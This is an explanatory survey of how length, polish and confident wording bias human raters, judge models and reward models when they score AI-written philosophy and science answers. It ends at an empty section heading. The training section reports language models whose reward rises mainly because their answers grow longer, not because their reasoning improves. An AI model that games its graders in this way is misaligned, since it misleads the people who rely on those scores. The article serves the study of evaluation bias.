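# Length, fluency and confidence biases in judging philosophical text written by AI

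## How AI answers in philosophy and in science are scored

Length bias, fluency bias and confidence bias are three ways in which a written answer's score can depend on something other than its merit. Merit is the quality a score should measure, which in philosophy is chiefly the quality of the reasoning. Among answers of equal merit, length bias is the effect of length on the score, fluency bias is the effect of polish, vocabulary or formatting, and confidence bias is the effect of assertive or hedged wording. These biases matter especially for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can write long, smooth and assured prose on almost any subject, whether or not the reasoning is good.

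In much of science, a grader can ignore the prose, because a physics problem may have one right number and a computer program either passes its tests or fails them. Philosophical answers can rarely be checked this way, so somebody has to read and judge them. There is some reason to expect AI's philosophical ability to lag behind its scientific ability. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that AI training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback, and that models are therefore typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. They want to measure performance on such tasks because much of the work of reducing risks from advanced AI is of this kind. But philosophical and scientific answers are mostly scored by different methods, so a gap between the scores is weak evidence of a gap in ability.

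The same group's earlier paper, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), calls the questions that cause this difficulty "conceptual". Roughly, a question is conceptual if people have no realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most questions about ethics, free will and consciousness qualify. Whether a certain chemical causes cancer does not, and neither does an open problem in mathematics, however hard. Some fields contain both kinds. In voting theory, a proof can settle whether a set of axioms is inconsistent, but the question of which properties a voting rule should have is conceptual.

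### Marking against an answer key

An answer key is a known correct result, test or proof check that a person or program uses to mark an answer. The simplest case is multiple choice. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, uses a text-matching script to extract the chosen option from the model's output. It uses a judge model (a language model that scores or compares answers) only when the output is malformed.

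Judge models also help score short exact answers, where "one half" and "0.5" should both count. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of hard questions from many disciplines, the judge model receives the correct answer along with the response. It is instructed to extract the final answer, not to try to solve the problem, and to "focus only on whether the answers match". The model being tested gets no credit for its explanation.

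With software, the key is usually a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker is stricter. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes an AI system that translated a widely used compression library into the language of the proof checker Lean, passed the test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. But the checker certifies only the statement it is given. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. A human still has to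 confirm that the formal statement is the theorem people care about.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on fifty unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. In one, the task is to find the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light by scattering off the electrons in a solid. A physicist would normally answer with a formula, but the same formula can take many equivalent forms, and Chandra and colleagues thought that using a judge model to compare them would add a source of error. So they added a paragraph that fixes the properties of the material and the speed of the axions, and asked for the rate at two particular axion masses, in stated units and a stated order. An AI agent (a language model with tools for searching the web and running code) gets this prompt,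 works alone for up to eight hours, and returns two numbers, which are scored on whether they match the answer key.

The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems. On a problem about black holes, two weaker agents took formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime from a published paper and failed to adapt them to the four dimensions in the question. They got no credit, and better exposition would not have earned them any. Answer keys do contain mistakes, but a wrong number in the key does not favour longer answers. Chandra and colleagues found mistakes when experts had to correct some of their own solutions, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) documents mistakes in the keys of several leading benchmarks.

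### Rating open-ended answers

An open-ended answer is a free-text answer with no answer key. It can be scored by a rater, a judge model or a reward model. A rater is a person who scores or compares answers, and a judge model can do the same job faster and more cheaply. A reward model is trained on preferences to give answers a numerical score, and developers often use it to train other models. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for quality. Its analysis also covers a version that takes two responses and returns a relative preference.

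Raters and judge models can score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. A single answer gets a number on a scale. Pairwise results are usually summarized as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the rater or judge model picks a given model's answer. Either method may use a rubric, a set of written criteria for what to score and how.

People and judge models can score the same material differently. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a language model propose counterexamples to a definition and another repair the definition, repeatedly, for twenty concepts. The judge model accepted roughly twice as many of the counterexamples as expert humans did, although the two agreed moderately well on which ones were better.

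Here, then, is a philosophical question on its way to a score. It comes from the dataset of rated critiques that Cooper and colleagues published in 2025, where a critique is a short argument against a stated position and language models wrote about half of the critiques. The position in this case claims to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought", that is, to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

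1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

The objection in one 28-word critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This sounds plausible but is wrong, because the premise is only a report of what somebody believes, and one can accept the report while thinking that Bertie should stay away from Madeline. A rater reads the position and the critique, which takes about 5 to 15 minutes for short texts, and consults a rubric with seven dimensions, including how central the attacked claim is, how far the critique refutes it, and how clear the critique is. All three raters gave this critique full marks for clarity, but their overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05.

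Cooper and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to judge the critique. Its output endorsed the mistaken objection, called the text "an excellent critique" and gave it an overall score of 0.9. They list this among the model's largest errors on the dataset, but they consider the way it went wrong, reaching a conclusion with very little thought, fairly typical. There was no answer key to check the judgment against, and the error was found by three people who had thought harder.

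Cooper and colleagues rate critiques because they think people who disagree about a philosophical conclusion, such as whether "ought" can follow from "is", can often agree on how good an argument is, especially in context. For example, an objection from infinite quantities of happiness is a sensible reply to someone who proposes utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare), but it is close to irrelevant if that person has explicitly limited the claim to finite cases. A reader can see this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

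The two ways of scoring do not correspond exactly to the two subjects. *JFinBench* uses both, since it also has essay questions, for which a judge model counts how many key points the answer covers. In physics, *PhysElite* (2026) gives each solution to an Olympiad-level problem one score for matching the reference answer and another for the quality of the derivation, judged step by step. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a judge model scores open-ended physics research with a rubric of twenty yes-or-no items worth half a point each.

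Some philosophy questions also have answer keys. DTBench, a test of decision theory, asks about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports results on the 407 DTBench multiple-choice questions that have objectively correct answers. The score excludes another 130 questions, which ask about attitudes on disputed matters. In August 2026, according to Cooper and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 right. Their test of judging arguments is scored differently. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and those of experts, times 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, a model that rated every argument as well as possible would reach only about 85, and the best models were still well below that. Scores from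 the two tests can appear on the same web page, but they aren't directly comparable.

### Correlation and bias

The better critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument targets the second premise. For "true" to support the conclusion, the premise has to mean that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do, which is a moral claim. The raters gave this critique 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. It is more than three times as long as the bad critique, but the extra words carry the reasoning, so its high scores should not be attributed to length bias. Good answers are often longer for this sort of reason, so length and score would be correlated on average even if raters never noticed length. Padding the bad critique to the same length without adding a new reason would reveal bias if its score went up.

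Reber and colleagues put the distinction in causal terms. Write R(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The naive method takes the average score of the long answers in some collection and subtracts the average score of the short ones. The quantity of interest is the average of

R(x, y_long) − R(x, y_short),

where the two versions of y are the same in everything except length. These can come apart badly. In one experiment Reber and colleagues took a classifier that tells positive film reviews from negative ones, for which length should make next to no difference, and treated its output as a score. Then they selected the reviews so that the long ones were more and more often positive. The naive method showed a growing effect of length, although the classifier had not changed at all. When they compared longer and shorter rewrites of the same reviews, with a correction for other changes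 that rewriting introduces, the effect stayed near zero.

With human raters, longer texts can tend to score higher even when length itself lowers the score. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, studied English essays by secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland. Of 350 essays that professional raters had scored highly, 218 were in the longest third of the collection and 22 in the shortest. Of 195 low-scoring essays, 15 were in the longest third and 147 in the shortest. Good arguments may need more space, or the professionals may have overvalued length. In an experiment, 84 trainee teachers scored 45 essays from 0 to 5, chosen so that short, medium and long texts were equally common at each level of quality. The short essays averaged 3.11 and the long ones 2.70.

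This result may not show a bias against length, as Fleckenstein and colleagues point out, because "equal quality" meant equal scores from the professionals. If the professionals were too generous to long essays, then a long essay with a score of 3 was worse than a short one with a 3, and the trainees may have been right. This problem is worse in philosophy. A physicist can establish merit with an answer key and then vary the length, but the merit of an argument about free will can usually be measured only by another rating.

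### A simple model of a rating

It helps to write the pieces as a sum:

rating = merit + length effect + fluency effect + confidence effect + noise

Each term is in the units of the rating scale, and the effects can be negative, as the length effect perhaps was for the trainee teachers. Noise covers everything else, such as a tired rater or an arbitrary choice between 0.60 and 0.65. Averaging over many ratings shrinks the noise. It does nothing to the other terms, because an effect that raters share pushes their scores in the same direction. (Claude Opus 4's 0.9 fits the scheme uncomfortably. It goes under noise for want of a better place, yet a second run could easily repeat the mistake.)

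Only the differences between two answers affect the result of a paired comparison. In an invented example, answer A has a merit of 0.60 and answer B has a merit of 0.55, but B is longer and gains 0.10 from its length. B then wins, 0.65 to 0.60, and the win rate counts this as a full win even though B's reasoning is weaker. Length, fluency and confidence have no effect on the axion problem's score because the marker is given only two numbers.

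Whether rewarding good writing is a bias depends on what the score is for. Cooper and colleagues designed their rubric so that insight and good writing can raise a middling critique from about 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation can fall to 0.5 if it is unclear, waffly and full of errors. A rater using that rubric shows fluency bias only if polish moves the score further than the criteria allow.

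Adding the terms also assumes that they do not interact, so that fifty extra words have the same effect on a good answer as on a bad one. Reber and colleagues need a similar assumption to prove that their method works, namely that the part of the score a rewrite changes by accident simply adds to the rest. Such assumptions may not hold. In the essay experiment, long essays averaged 0.19 points less than short ones among those of medium and high quality, but the difference was 0.84 points among weak essays.

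## The effect of length on scores

Two answers can have the same number of words while only one of them has used the words to reason. In this invented example, the position under attack is hedonism about well-being, the view that how well a life goes for a person depends only on how pleasant or painful it feels from the inside. Here is an objection in 150 words:

> You hold that how well a life goes for someone depends only on how it feels to that person. Take two men, Albert and Bruno, whose lives feel exactly alike. Both believe that their wives love them and their friends respect them. Albert is right. But Bruno's wife stays for the money, and his friends mock him whenever he leaves the room. He never suspects any of this, and he dies content. On your view, their lives went equally well because they felt the same. But Bruno's life went worse for him, because he wanted his wife to love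 him, not just to feel that she did, and he never got that. So how well a life goes depends on something besides how it feels, and hedonism is false.

The padded version makes the same objection in 400 words. Its second sentence is four times as long as the original sentence but adds nothing: "Take, for the sake of illustration, two men, whom we may call Albert and Bruno, and whose lives, considered purely from the inside, feel exactly alike, so that nothing in the experience of the one differs from anything in the experience of the other."

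The extended version also has 400 words, but its extra 250 words cover a reply that a hedonist could make and an answer to it. Perhaps we pity Bruno only because deceptions usually come out and hurt people, and we carry this expectation over into a story that rules it out. The answer is that such pity should fade once discovery is impossible, just as people stop worrying about a risk when they learn that it came to nothing. Yet somebody who learns the truth after Bruno's funeral still pities him, so the hedonist has to find another explanation.

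Suppose a rater gives the short version 0.55, the padded version 0.65 and the extended version 0.80. The padded version adds no new reasons, so its gain of 0.10 over the short version is length bias. The extended version is as long as the padded one, so the 0.15 difference between them is due to better reasoning. Someone who compared only the short and extended versions would see a difference of 0.25 but couldn't tell how much of it was due to the reasoning.

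This split depends on what the rubric counts as merit. If the rubric takes off 0.05 for waffle, the padded version deserves only 0.50, and its length has gained it 0.15. The extended version's lead of 0.25 over the short one is then 0.15 bias and 0.10 merit. (Both calculations assume that 250 extra words have the same effect on the rater whatever they contain.)

### Why longer answers can score higher

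The most innocent reason longer answers score higher is that they have room for more points. But more points also mean more chances to include one that a particular reader is hoping for. If each point has a 20% chance of being one of these, an answer with four independent points has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of including at least one. Adding three weak arguments to a strong objection to hedonism does not improve the objection, but it will raise the score from any reader who rewards the points they hoped for and overlooks the rest.

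Length can also suggest effort. A person who writes 400 words on hedonism has probably thought about it longer than one who writes 150, so a teacher who treats length as a sign of care will often be right. This inference fails for language models, because a model can produce the extra 250 words in seconds.

Training can then make answers longer. If raters pick the longer answer somewhat more often than not, a reward model can easily learn to favor length, and the language model trained with it can easily produce longer answers. The next group of raters then sees these longer answers.

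### Early findings on judge models and training

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test much like the comparison between the short and the padded objection. The researchers took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that five items became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in only 2. All three models correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

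Because people may also like longer answers, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compares judge models' choices with human ones. In a large set of conversations where people had picked the more helpful of two versions, they tended to pick the longer one. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had picked the longer version, but much less often when they had picked the shorter one, because it still tended to choose the longer one. The paper's measure of this imbalance is zero when agreement does not depend on length. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

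Saito and colleagues' measure uses human choices as the standard, which makes sense if the judge model is meant to stand in for human raters. It differs from length bias as defined here. If people overvalue length, a judge model that copies them perfectly scores zero on this measure but is still biased.

The early test closest to philosophical writing is from research on debate, in which language models argue for rival answers and a judge picks a winner. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), researchers told the debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debaters' chess-style ratings rose with the word count. Earlier, the researchers had been unable to tell whether a change to their prompts had improved the arguments or only lengthened them.

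In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) took language models that had learned from example answers and trained them further against reward models. On one set of general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the total gain in reward came from higher rewards at a given length, and the rest came from the move to longer answers. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same band. The share was 15% in a more restrained training run. On other material, it was 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

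Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on the number of tokens. On the general questions, the model trained with this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. Other language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured longer answers. But length can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers than the formula did (141 tokens on average against 118), and these won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that training for length, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, also makes a model's writing more descriptive.

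### Desirability and information mass

A preference for longer answers could be a preference for words or for what the words contain. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that it is mostly the latter. They assume that the quality of answer z to prompt x, in the eyes of a given judge, breaks down as

quality(z | x) ∝ desirability(z | x) + information mass(z | x).

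Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and by definition it does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the content is unpredictable given the prompt. A model's answer wins when it has higher quality than a reference answer.

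To test this, Hu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 to write answers to 805 everyday requests, to write the reference answers, and to judge between them. Answers written with no special instructions have a win rate of 50% by construction. The researchers first lowered desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant, by asking for answers that were illogical, biased, self-contradictory, abusive or full of unrelated details. All of these won far less than half the time. Pasting the same answer three times also brought the win rate below 50%, because it adds length but no information. When they varied the information instead, concise answers won 16.0% of the time and detailed answers 65.8%. When 25 people who worked in technology judged the same material, concise answers won 10.8% of the time and detailed answers 61.6%.

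Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write answers in five length ranges and compared each set with the reference answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average words | Information mass per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Information mass rises all the way down the table, but the win rate falls at the end. Hu and colleagues explain the fall by saying that very long answers lose desirability, for example because they become less consistent. That is plausible, but hard to reconcile with a definition of desirability as independent of length. Adding desirability and information mass together is also an assumption. The experiments show that the win rate moves in the expected direction when either one changes, but they do not establish how much each contributes.

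For philosophy, the bigger difficulty is that more information mass doesn't always make a text better. The extended objection has more information than the short one, but so would a version that added 250 words on the history of hedonism, and entropy doesn't distinguish these two additions. A judge model that responds to information will reward both. Rewarding the history is length bias in practice, even though the judge model is responding to content rather than word count.

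The same study supports the account of how training spreads the preference for longer answers. All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested scored detailed answers higher on average than ordinary ones, and ordinary answers higher than concise ones. The study also suggests that training on preferences does more than lengthen answers. For the largest model they examined, this training raised the win rate by 8.3 points against the usual reference answers and by 7.0 points against reference answers of similar length.

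### Do newer judge models still prefer longer answers?

In *AudioJudge* (2025), which tested models that judge spoken answers, every model still favoured the longer answer on pairs that had been rated as ties. This hardly affected the ranking of the systems being compared, partly because no system benefited more than the others. The ranking could have changed if one system had consistently given longer answers than the rest.

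By 2026, judge models differed in whether they preferred longer text. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a comparison of nine ways to reduce bias, tested five models on 50 pairs of texts. One text in each pair was about 2.8 times as long as the other, but the two were equivalent, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter text, at −0.12. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a margin of only six verdicts, so the evidence for that preference is tentative.

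Soumik added 25 pairs, each consisting of a complete answer and the same answer cut off partway. All five judge models picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so Claude Sonnet 4 was not choosing texts just because they were shorter.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) reports a larger test with newer models. The paper mainly studies typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text, but it also tests seven ordinary judge models on the same prompts. The test used 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers of similar length, one of them clearer and more coherent. GPT-4 Turbo padded one of the two with relevant but redundant sentences. For example, it changed a plain statement of a pen's price to "it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1". The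 prompt told the judge models not to let length influence them. The table gives the share of verdicts for the better answer.

| Judge model | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
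| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo still shifted towards whichever answer was padded, as it had in 2023, while the five models from 2026 shifted away from it. Lukassen and colleagues based their test on an older benchmark that padded only the worse answer. On that benchmark alone, the 2026 models look almost free of bias, because they already preferred the better answer nearly every time and marking down the worse one for padding could hardly change their verdicts. Their bias against padding appeared only when the better answer was padded.

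Lukassen and colleagues count these changed verdicts as bias, and some surely are. But the better answer was better because it was clearer, and padding makes a text less clear, so in some pairs the padded answer may no longer have been the better one. In those cases the new verdict would be correct.

The padding in this test was redundant by design, and even the GPT-4 of 2023 mostly did not reward that kind, so the results don't show that length no longer raises scores. A 2026 judge model might still reward padding that is informative but irrelevant, such as 250 words on the history of hedonism. A judge model that penalizes padding can also bias a comparison against longer text. If it gave the padded objection 0.50 and the short one 0.55 under a rubric that does not penalize padding, the length effect would be −0.05, and a wordy model would lose to a concise one with equally good arguments.

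### Length in human essay marking

Research on human raters goes back much further. Fleckenstein and colleagues reviewed it and report that most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between the length of a written response and its score. In one study, the number of words and its square alone accounted for 53% of the variation in human ratings. There is evidence that one automatic essay scorer modelled on human ratings gave length even more weight than the human raters did, which was an early form of the reward model problem.

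Fleckenstein and colleagues' own data include 2,389 professionally scored student essays. Longer essays might score higher only because students with better English write more. To check this, they combined each student's English grade, reading and listening results, and confidence in writing English into a measure of proficiency. Proficiency and background factors such as gender and cognitive ability together explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding the number of words raised this to 62%.

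The extra 24 points are too large to ignore, but they don't measure bias, because the rubric's criteria included well-developed ideas and the proficiency measure doesn't capture how well a student can develop an idea.

The trainee teachers who preferred shorter essays had no experience of rating such texts. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that the trainees saw writing in a foreign language mainly as a matter of avoiding mistakes, and longer texts usually contain more mistakes. The professionals had learned to mark short timed essays, in which a student who writes a lot has probably developed a point. Expectations also vary with the type of text, so a long email can seem rambling where a long essay seems thorough. By the same reasoning, a philosopher who admires two-line counterexamples may react to length differently from one who expects every reply to get an answer.

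One sensible proposal is to train raters on examples that vary in length at every score level, so that they learn to separate length from score. General rating experience does not seem to teach them this. Two studies in the review compared experienced raters with novices, and both found a slightly stronger link between length and score among the experienced raters.

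## The effect of polished prose on scores

Polish is harder to measure than length because it covers many features of a text, and readers can react to it in opposite ways. The objection to hedonism in the story of Albert and Bruno can be put plainly as "Bruno's life went worse for him because he wanted his wife to love him, and she didn't". A grander version might be "Bruno's flourishing suffers constitutive diminution through the non-satisfaction of his desire for authentic affective reciprocity". Some readers will find the plain sentence more convincing because they follow it at once, while others may suspect that the grand one is deeper. If the two sentences get different scores under a rubric that ignores style, the difference is fluency bias.

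### Why easy text seems truer

"Processing fluency" is psychologists' term for how easy or hard mental work, such as reading, feels. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes how easily people recognize a word or image from how easily they work out its meaning. A clear font helps with recognition, and a familiar example helps with meaning.

*Processing of veracity cues* describes a classic experiment by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (not the Reber who studied reward models). They showed people factual statements, some true and some false, printed on a white background in either black or yellow, which is harder to read. After one reading, people judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict. They judged the black statements true more often than that, regardless of whether the statements were true.

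Wording can affect judgments much as ink colour does. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* lists an experiment in which people judged aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed. The usual explanation is that people find it pleasant when something is easy to process, and they carry that feeling over to whatever they are judging. *Make It Short and Easy* gives this explanation, drawing on a review by the psychologists Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer.

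According to *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, ease of processing tends to sway judgments most when people have little other information. That is a reason to worry about ratings of philosophy, where a rater can't look up the answer. But a rater who works through an argument has other information to use, so an effect found with one-line trivia claims may be much weaker for a whole critique.

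Philosophers also rely on intuitions about imagined cases such as Bruno's. *Affectivism about intuitions* proposes that intuitions are a kind of feeling, and treats research on fluency as preliminary evidence for this. If so, telling Bruno's story in smooth prose could make hedonism seem more clearly false without adding any reason to reject it.

### Needlessly long words

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. The paper's five experiments suggest that this usually has the opposite effect.

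In one of Oppenheimer's experiments, 71 undergraduates each read an excerpt from an application for graduate study in English and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some excerpts kept their original wording. In others, Oppenheimer replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, changing either every third eligible word or all of them. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered excerpts −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1. Because such swaps can produce bad English, Oppenheimer also did the reverse, replacing the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original.

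Another experiment used philosophy. Thirty-nine students read the first paragraph of Descartes' Fourth Meditation in one of two published English translations, one plainer than the other. Half of them learned that Descartes had written it. These are their average ratings of the author's intelligence:

| | Plainer translation | More complex translation |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes named as author | 6.5 | 5.6 |
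| Author anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The plainer wording raised ratings in both cases, but Descartes' name raised them about twice as much. The sample was small, and the difference between the translations would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. The students rated the author rather than the reasoning, which was the same in both translations.

The effect can reverse if readers notice where the difficulty comes from. An awkward font lowered the author's rating from 4.50 to 4.04. But in an experiment with only 27 students, Oppenheimer printed an essay on a printer low on toner, and readers of the faded copies rated its author 5.0, compared with 4.0 from readers of normal copies. Oppenheimer suggests that readers could see the toner had nothing to do with the author, tried to ignore the difficulty, and overcorrected.

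All of this concerns needless complexity. Oppenheimer points out that a long word can be the most precise one and that experts may find their own jargon easy to read. A philosopher of mind will probably read "supervenience" faster than a sentence explaining it. Prose without the expected jargon might also mark its author as an outsider.

### When obscurity impresses

Obscure prose seems to help some writers. Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* that readers of revered intellectuals often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp", and traces this to the psychology of trust and interpretation. A reader who trusts the author will assume that a baffling passage means something, and may blame themselves for not understanding it. Sperber thinks this overappreciation can escalate as it spreads through a population, presumably because each new admirer gives the next reader another reason to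 trust the guru.

People can also find depth in obscure statements that don't come from a guru. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) took statements from websites that string buzzwords together at random, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In their first study, 279 Canadian undergraduates rated how profound ten of these were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound".

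The set-up probably raised this figure, because the instructions introduced the study as one about how people experience the profound, and four of the five possible answers were degrees of profundity. The differences between students are better evidence. Those who did better on a vocabulary test or on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer gave lower ratings (correlations of −0.37 and −0.33). Pennycook and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might be taken in. They may be generally ready to accept statements as meaningful, and they may fail to notice that vague ones need a second look.

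Statements such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" are short, grammatical and easy to read, but it is hard to say what they mean. A text can therefore gain from being both smooth and obscure. This should worry anyone who scores AI prose, because language models rarely write clumsy sentences, even when the content is empty.

Irrelevant technical detail can also impress readers. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. Some people got a version with an added remark about brain scans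 and the frontal lobe, which explained nothing further. The remark raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, according to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). It did not raise them among 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when they included it.

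Väth and colleagues repeated the study online with 430 people, whose expertise ranged from no high-school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience. The irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, and experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained it. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small difference given that the bad ones were not explanations at all. They cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience has a mild but clear effect on laypeople.

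Part of this could be length bias, since the extra sentence makes the explanation longer. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a study of 322 people, longer explanations got higher ratings. But according to Väth and colleagues, several studies have shown that length alone does not explain the appeal of neuroscience.

### What to expect from a philosopher

None of these experiments had philosophers rate arguments, so applying them to philosophy is partly guesswork. A philosopher scoring a short critique by an unknown author on a familiar topic will probably favour plain writing in most cases. They can follow the argument, have no special reason to trust the author, and will resent having to work to find a simple point. The author's fame doesn't obviously change this, since in the Descartes experiment the harder translation scored lower by about the same amount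 whether or not his name was on it.

Obscure writing is more likely to impress readers who can't tell whether it makes sense but have some reason to think it does, such as the author's reputation or technical apparatus that looks like expertise. This can happen to professionals too, because expertise in philosophy is narrow. An ethicist may be no better at judging a critique full of modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity) than a novice is at judging a passage about the frontal lobe. If the argument doesn't need the logic, a logician will mark the critique down for including it, but the ethicist may give it extra credit.

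### Formatting, tone and wording in judge models

"Style" could mean grammar, vocabulary, formatting or tone, and one of these might affect a judge model's scores while the others do not. Early warnings did not always distinguish them. In 2024, Benjamin Feuer and colleagues reported in *Style Outweighs Substance* that judge models prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety.

Soumik later isolated the effect of formatting by making 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points. Measured in the same way as the preference for longer text, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting had a stronger effect than length on every model except Llama 3.3.

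Judges may be right to prefer markdown if it makes an answer easier to use. To check this, two people judged 30 of the pairs, and on average they preferred markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time and the other four judge models between 73% and 97%. Two people are a small sample for judging how readable a format is, but the gap between them and those four models is wide. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may also treat formatting differently, since the response to padding changed so much between generations.

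In philosophy, formatting can affect the reasoning itself. Numbering the premises of the Aunt Dahlia argument makes it easier to see which one fails. Breaking the Bruno objection into bullet points could easily remove the "because" and the "so" that make it an argument, yet a judge model strongly biased toward markdown might still score the bulleted version higher.

There is less research on tone. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) treats it as a bias separate from length, in which a judge model may mistake polite or emotional wording for quality. The paper also lists a bias towards answers that cite research or experts, even when the references are irrelevant or invented. Such references would work much like the frontal lobe remark, and a philosophical answer can do the same by name-dropping Kant and Levinas.

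Tests that isolate grammar or vocabulary are harder to find. Asking a language model to "improve the writing" of a critique changes both, and usually the length too, so if the new version scored higher, it would be unclear which change was responsible. Oppenheimer's thesaurus method would be easy to repeat with judge models.

### Marking texts down for being AI-written

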